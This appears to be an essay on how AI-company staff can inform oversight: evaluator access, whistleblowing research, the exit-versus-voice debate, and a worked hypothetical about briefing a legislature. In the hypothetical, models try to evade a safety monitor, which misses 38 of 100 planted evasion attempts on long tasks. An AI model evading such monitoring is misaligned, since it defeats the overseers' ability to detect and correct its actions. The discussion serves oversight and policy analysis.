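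Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says evaluators also cannot read OpenAI's Slack. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators who may speak only to people the company has chosen will probably find fewer of those blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. He is right that the published terms give evaluators less access than an employee has. But these are pilots that no law required, and OpenAI allows Apollo to say publicly what it could not examine. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve an evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model before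 METR (2026) could publish it.

Anthropic's terms also have an important gap. Both companies keep model architecture off limits, yet the argument over Astra was about whether its architecture hid its reasoning. An evaluator can partly get around this without seeing the design, by measuring how much of a model's reasoning people can follow. But an engineer who knows that next year's design will be harder to monitor could not simply explain why. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is too favorable, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors or end their access.

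### The White House deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires even less of companies in this respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and two other companies signed it on 29 September, two days before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce them in court. The White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

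A company could meet that deadline without giving its engineers any new freedom to speak, for example by hiring an external auditor who reads documents the company has selected and interviews its head of compliance. The terms of the contracts will therefore be more informative than the number of companies that sign one by the end of the year. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access. Staff would gain much of what Boeing's representatives gained in 2020 if a contract guaranteed both, let employees approach the auditor themselves, and barred the company from punishing them for honest answers. There would still be no regulator with the power to fine a manager who interfered.

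## Deciding whether to speak, stay or leave

A good audit contract could protect staff who answer an auditor's questions, but most engineers who disagree with what their company tells a government have no such protection. They have to decide whether to speak, to whom, and whether to stay at the company. Much of the discussion of that choice uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

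### Hirschman's account

Hirschman asked how declining organisations might recover. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but seldom what it is. People who speak up can tell managers what to fix. Managers can ignore them, but Hirschman argued that this is less likely if those people might otherwise leave.

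Suppose a safety engineer asks for a safeguard that would cost the company $5 million, and losing the engineer would cost it $20 million in delays. If managers think there is a 30% chance that the engineer will resign over a refusal, refusing has an expected cost of $6 million and the safeguard is cheaper. If they think the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $4 million and they will refuse. An engineer who would never leave has no leverage of this kind, and neither does one who will leave whatever the managers do. Unvested equity weakens the threat because managers know that an engineer who would forfeit $3 million by leaving will probably stay.

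When leaving is easy, an organisation can also lose its critics. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. Losing their fares put little pressure on the railways because the state covered the losses. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that departures had cut the staff working on the safety of human-level AI from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks, and the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. The departures may have helped cause these changes, resulted from them, or both.

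Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps people in an organization long enough for speaking up to work, but it can also make them easy to ignore. He described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became the accepted dissenters in President Johnson's administration, whose objections everyone expected and therefore discounted. A safety engineer who objects to every launch but still works on each one could end up in the same position.

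Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization doesn't always free people from the harm it does. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but an engineer who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever the company builds, so leaving is mainly a way to speak from outside the company.

In a 1993 essay on the collapse of East Germany, Hirschman revised the idea that exit weakens voice. Thousands of people fled to the West in 1989, which encouraged others to march, some chanting that they were staying. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic had a similar effect. The Irish Times reported that AI workers then urged their top executives to pause development, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the companies needed to "slow down". Resigning quietly mostly removes a critic from the company, but resigning publicly can also lead several other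 workers to voice criticism.

### What whistleblowing costs

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from two public lists of notable cases. The 30 cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

Employers retaliated against 17 of these 30 whistleblowers, and possibly against three more (57–67%), most often through harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%, helped 17–30%, and made little difference to the others. These figures are ranges because the record is incomplete. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outside party.

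The 57–67% range does not estimate an engineer's chance of suffering retaliation, because the lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded, and retaliation helps to make a case famous. The lists leave out people who raised a problem, saw it fixed and went back to work, as well as people who lost their jobs and changed nothing. The sample is also small. Even for famous cases alone, 17 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

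The same bias makes internal reporting look worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 employees take problems to their managers, who quietly fix 900 of them. Of the other 100 employees, whom the managers ignore, ten go to a newspaper and become famous. A study of those ten would find that internal reporting failed every time, although it worked in 90% of cases. Beri and Baker reply that studies without their bias towards famous cases also found that whistleblowers move towards outsiders over time. This supports the pattern among people who keep reporting, but it doesn't show how many people never needed to report again.

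Fear of retaliation is only one of the things that keep people quiet. At least 43% of the whistleblowers in the sample feared retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% faced social pressure, such as disapproval from colleagues. A law that bans retaliation does little about the doubt or the social pressure. Social pressure may be especially strong in AI because the industry is small and tight-knit, as Beri and Baker point out.

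Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 whistleblowers whose lawsuits on the US government's behalf had ended in settlements. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies they sued, 18 had first tried to get the problem fixed internally. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The law entitled them to a share of the money recovered, and the median payment was $3 million, but many felt that the money had not made up for what they went through. The study included only successful cases, so it can't show how people fared when their cases failed, though they presumably had the same stress and no payment.

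### Who exposes fraud, and whether money helps

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines how 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that were revealed by a whistleblower of some kind, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Among the employees whose identity was known, 82% had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

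Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Fraud in health care often cheats the government, so employees can sue on its behalf and collect a share of the money recovered. The comparison suggests that rewards lead more employees to report fraud, though fraud may also be easier for hospital staff to see than for bank staff. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which also found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review found conflicting evidence on whether rewards crowd out moral motives.

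At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a moral motive, and all the drug-industry whistleblowers who spoke to Kesselheim and colleagues said that money was not why they joined the lawsuit. Whistleblowers have an obvious interest in saying so. Even if they were all sincere, a reward could still matter, because someone who wants to do the right thing may be unable to afford it.

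However, engineers can't count on a reward to replace their salary. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that their information leads to. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. The odds for each whistleblower are better than 47 in 24,980, because tips can take years to lead to an award and one person can send many.

For AI, the fines are also too small. SB 53 offers no rewards, and its highest civil penalty is $1 million. If California adopted the SEC's percentages, an engineer whose report led to the highest penalty would receive $100,000 to $300,000, while the engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $3 million in unvested equity. Raising the percentage would not make up the difference, because the reward has to stay below the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the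 profit. Beri and Baker recommend much larger sanctions as well as a generous share for the whistleblower.

The usual objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little harm unless they succeed, in which case companies come to expect fines either way and have less reason to obey the law. That holds for an agency with enough staff to sort the tips, but they note that critics consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small to do so.

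### The case for leaving

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He led the writing of the safety reports that the company publishes with its major models, and oversaw 12 of them. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens safeguards as problems appear, but that AI now needs the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him saying the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

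According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but said its speed made this next to impossible. That is a strong reason to leave when the problem is how the whole company works, because an engineer who wins an argument about one safeguard may find that several more launches have gone ahead in the meantime.

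OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" in a reply reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. This revealed no secret but gave officials something to check, since a legislator could ask OpenAI how many such people it employs.

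An engineer who leaves no longer has to fear dismissal but is still bound by the confidentiality agreement. The Right to Warn letter, written by AI company staff, complains that these agreements stop them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in Computer Weekly). A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in October can describe the culture for years but may know nothing about the models the company is testing by spring.

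Some people think that safety-minded staff have a duty to leave. Under their strategy, called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), anyone who believes that their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and explain why to the media and to governments. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against SURA in the autumn of 2026. He wanted safety-minded people to stay because he wanted to keep open a fallback that depends on them, in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make the most powerful systems safer before less careful rivals catch up.

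The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want their side to dominate, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to stay. He also noted that the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

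The disagreement depends partly on whether a careful company's lead would make AI any safer, which a single engineer can't settle. The engineer can better judge what staying has achieved so far, for example by listing the decisions the company changed in the past year because the engineer objected. If the list is empty, the hope of influencing the next decision is a weak reason to stay.

### The case for staying

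The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is for employees who stay. The Irish Times reports that it started informally and that its founders wanted better safeguards and a way for staff to jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She acknowledged that many staff were wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

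Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees of AI companies have a lot of leverage. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together, even if there are only two of them, but they lose that protection if they strike over something unrelated to their work. The post argues that scarcity protects top researchers better than the law does, because a company could hardly replace a dozen of them at once. It also suggests that staff at two companies could agree that neither group would build a design that makes models harder to monitor, although this might be on the border of legality.

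The argument is stronger for groups than for individuals. OpenAI was willing to lose three safety researchers in October, but it might have hesitated to lose 30. An engineer who organises colleagues is also harder to dismiss as the one person who always objects.

Google's staff have changed company policy by protesting, but not reliably. Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* reports that in 2018 employees campaigned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse all classified work, but Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful use", according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise. JS Tan, an organiser who has written a history of the movement,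 told Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that technology companies at first gave in to open letters but later began to retaliate against the people who wrote them.

Lovely adds a reason to act soon. AI researchers are trying to automate their own work, and if they succeed, their employers will no longer need them. An engineer who stays now to have more influence in five years may therefore be making a mistake.

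Some jobs also have to be done from inside a company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from a grant-making foundation to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models, which outsiders can only criticise. Carlsmith told readers that communications staff at both organisations had seen the post before publication and that the views in it were personal.

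The podcaster Rob Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks this works because companies fear that people who see them as "the bad guys" will be harder to hire and keep. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Wiblin asked the company's employees to tell it the proposal was bad. Objecting internally like this relies on Hirschman's mechanism, and employees can do it without resigning or revealing secrets.

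### A briefing with an awkward test result

Suppose a California legislative committee is considering a bill to require outside tests of the monitors AI companies use to watch their own models. One company's policy director has testified that its monitor catches 97% of a model's attempts to evade oversight. That figure comes from a published test on tasks lasting less than an hour. The committee then asks the company for someone to explain how monitoring works, and the company chooses an engineer who ran a later, unpublished test on tasks of eight hours or more. In that test, which the policy director had never heard of, the monitor missed 38 of 100 planted attempts.

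No general procedure can replace a lawyer who knows the engineer's contract. But the engineer can work through most of the decision before the briefing, starting with their role.

When a company picks an engineer to brief a committee, the engineer speaks for the company. The company may decide which subjects the engineer covers, but it may not tell the engineer to mislead anyone. The engineer should ask the committee's staff whether the briefing is public, whether members will ask questions, and whether the answers will be under oath. If the answers will be under oath, the engineer needs legal advice before attending, because a misleading answer could be a crime.

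The type of information also matters. The 38 misses are a technical finding, and telling the committee about them would correct an honest mistake without accusing anyone or judging the bill. The log of how the model got past the monitor is more sensitive, since it could help an attacker or another model do the same. None of this is public, so the confidentiality agreement probably covers even the number of misses.

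A monitor that caught 97% of attempts would miss about three in 100, so chance can't explain 38 misses. How serious the misses are depends on how the company uses its models. If a tenth of its tasks last eight hours or more, and models try to evade oversight equally often on short and long tasks, the monitor catches 93.5% of attempts overall (0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 62%), which is fairly close to the published 97%. But the committee wants to know whether companies can watch models that work alone for days, and for those the published figure is badly misleading. Before relying on the result, the engineer should ask a colleague to check the scoring. AIWI also runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

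The engineer has little legal protection. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the director's mistake is probably not a violation that the engineer could report under section 1102.5. The engineer might argue that an unreliable monitor creates a catastrophic danger, but SB 53 does not protect reporting such a danger to a legislative committee. The engineer most needs an independent lawyer at this point, to advise on whether the briefing counts as testimony, what the confidentiality agreement covers, and what the engineer could lose, such as equity or, if they come from abroad, a visa. AIWI can connect insiders with lawyers who work for free, and the nonprofit Psst gives legal advice to technology workers.

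The engineer should then email the policy director and the head of the testing team, well before the briefing. The engineer could explain that the 97% covers only short tasks, that a later test on long tasks found far more misses, and that the committee will probably rely on the published figure. The engineer should also propose a correction and ask for an answer by a particular date. AIWI suggests first asking how likely senior managers are to be unaware of a problem. Here the director doesn't know, so a simple correction is much more likely.

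An internal email does make a later anonymous leak riskier because, as Astral Codex Ten warns, companies can easily connect the leak with the employee who complained about the same thing earlier. Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, only four sought anonymity, and two of them lost it. Anonymity offers little protection in this case anyway, because few people know about the test and the engineer will be sitting in front of the committee. But once the company has read the email, it will find it much harder to claim good faith if it repeats the 97% as a general figure.

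At the briefing, the engineer should say who employs them, that the company chose them and reviewed their slides, and that they own its shares. They should also mention interests on the other side, such as a possible promotion if the bill would double the size of the testing team.

The last decision is what to say about the monitor. The least revealing statement is not always honest, as these possible answers show.

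| What the engineer could say | What the committee would probably believe | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Our test found that the monitor catches 97% of attempts." | The monitor works about this well on all tasks | Nothing new |
| "I can't discuss unpublished results." | There may be other results, but 97% is the best figure available | Very little |
| "The 97% covers tasks of under an hour. Please don't apply it to longer ones." | Nobody has shown that the monitor works on long tasks | A limit that readers can find in the published test |
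| "A later test on longer tasks found many more misses. The company can give you the details in confidence." | The monitor is much weaker on long tasks | That an unfavourable result exists |
| "It missed 38 of 100, and here is how the model got past it." | The monitor is much weaker on long tasks | The result and a way to defeat the monitor |

The first answer is true but misleading, and the last reveals more than the committee needs. If the company approves, the engineer should give the fourth answer, which corrects the mistake and keeps the method private. Ideally the company would also send the committee a written correction, so that the engineer isn't the only source.

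If the company refuses, the third answer is the least revealing honest one. It uses only published facts, though the lawyer should check the wording. The committee will still know less than it should, but it will no longer be relying on the wrong number. If a member asks directly whether any test has gone worse, the engineer can't truthfully answer no. They can say that they are not free to discuss unpublished tests and suggest that the member ask the company in writing.

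If the company forbids even the third answer, the engineer should decline to give the briefing. Resigning the night before would achieve less than it seems to, because the confidentiality agreement would still apply and the company could send a colleague who has never heard of the second test.

### Two changes to the facts

Suppose the policy director had read the result before testifying and claimed 97% for all tasks anyway. The engineer would then be considering whether to report wrongdoing, rather than correct a mistake. Legal protection would be stronger, because a knowingly misleading statement about how the company controls a catastrophic risk may break SB 53, and section 1102.5 would probably cover a report of it. In this case the engineer should see a lawyer before writing to anyone inside the company, because an email would warn the director and give the company time to prepare a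 case against the engineer.

De George's conditions would still favour an internal report first if someone independent of the director, such as a board committee, could act on it. Otherwise the engineer has good reason to go to the Attorney General, who can demand the test records. The engineer should not give the briefing on the company's behalf in the meantime. A public accusation at the briefing would be riskier than a confidential report and would probably achieve less, because the committee members being briefed can't examine the logs on the spot.

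Suppose instead that the director acted honestly and the second test consisted of only eight attempts, of which the monitor missed one. Even a monitor that catches 97% of attempts will miss at least one of eight about 22% of the time (1 − 0.97^8), so the result is too weak to contradict the testimony, and the engineer has no reason to break a confidence over it. The third answer is still right, because the published test covers only short tasks. Inside the company, the engineer should ask for a larger test and for the result to go to the policy team before anyone testifies again.
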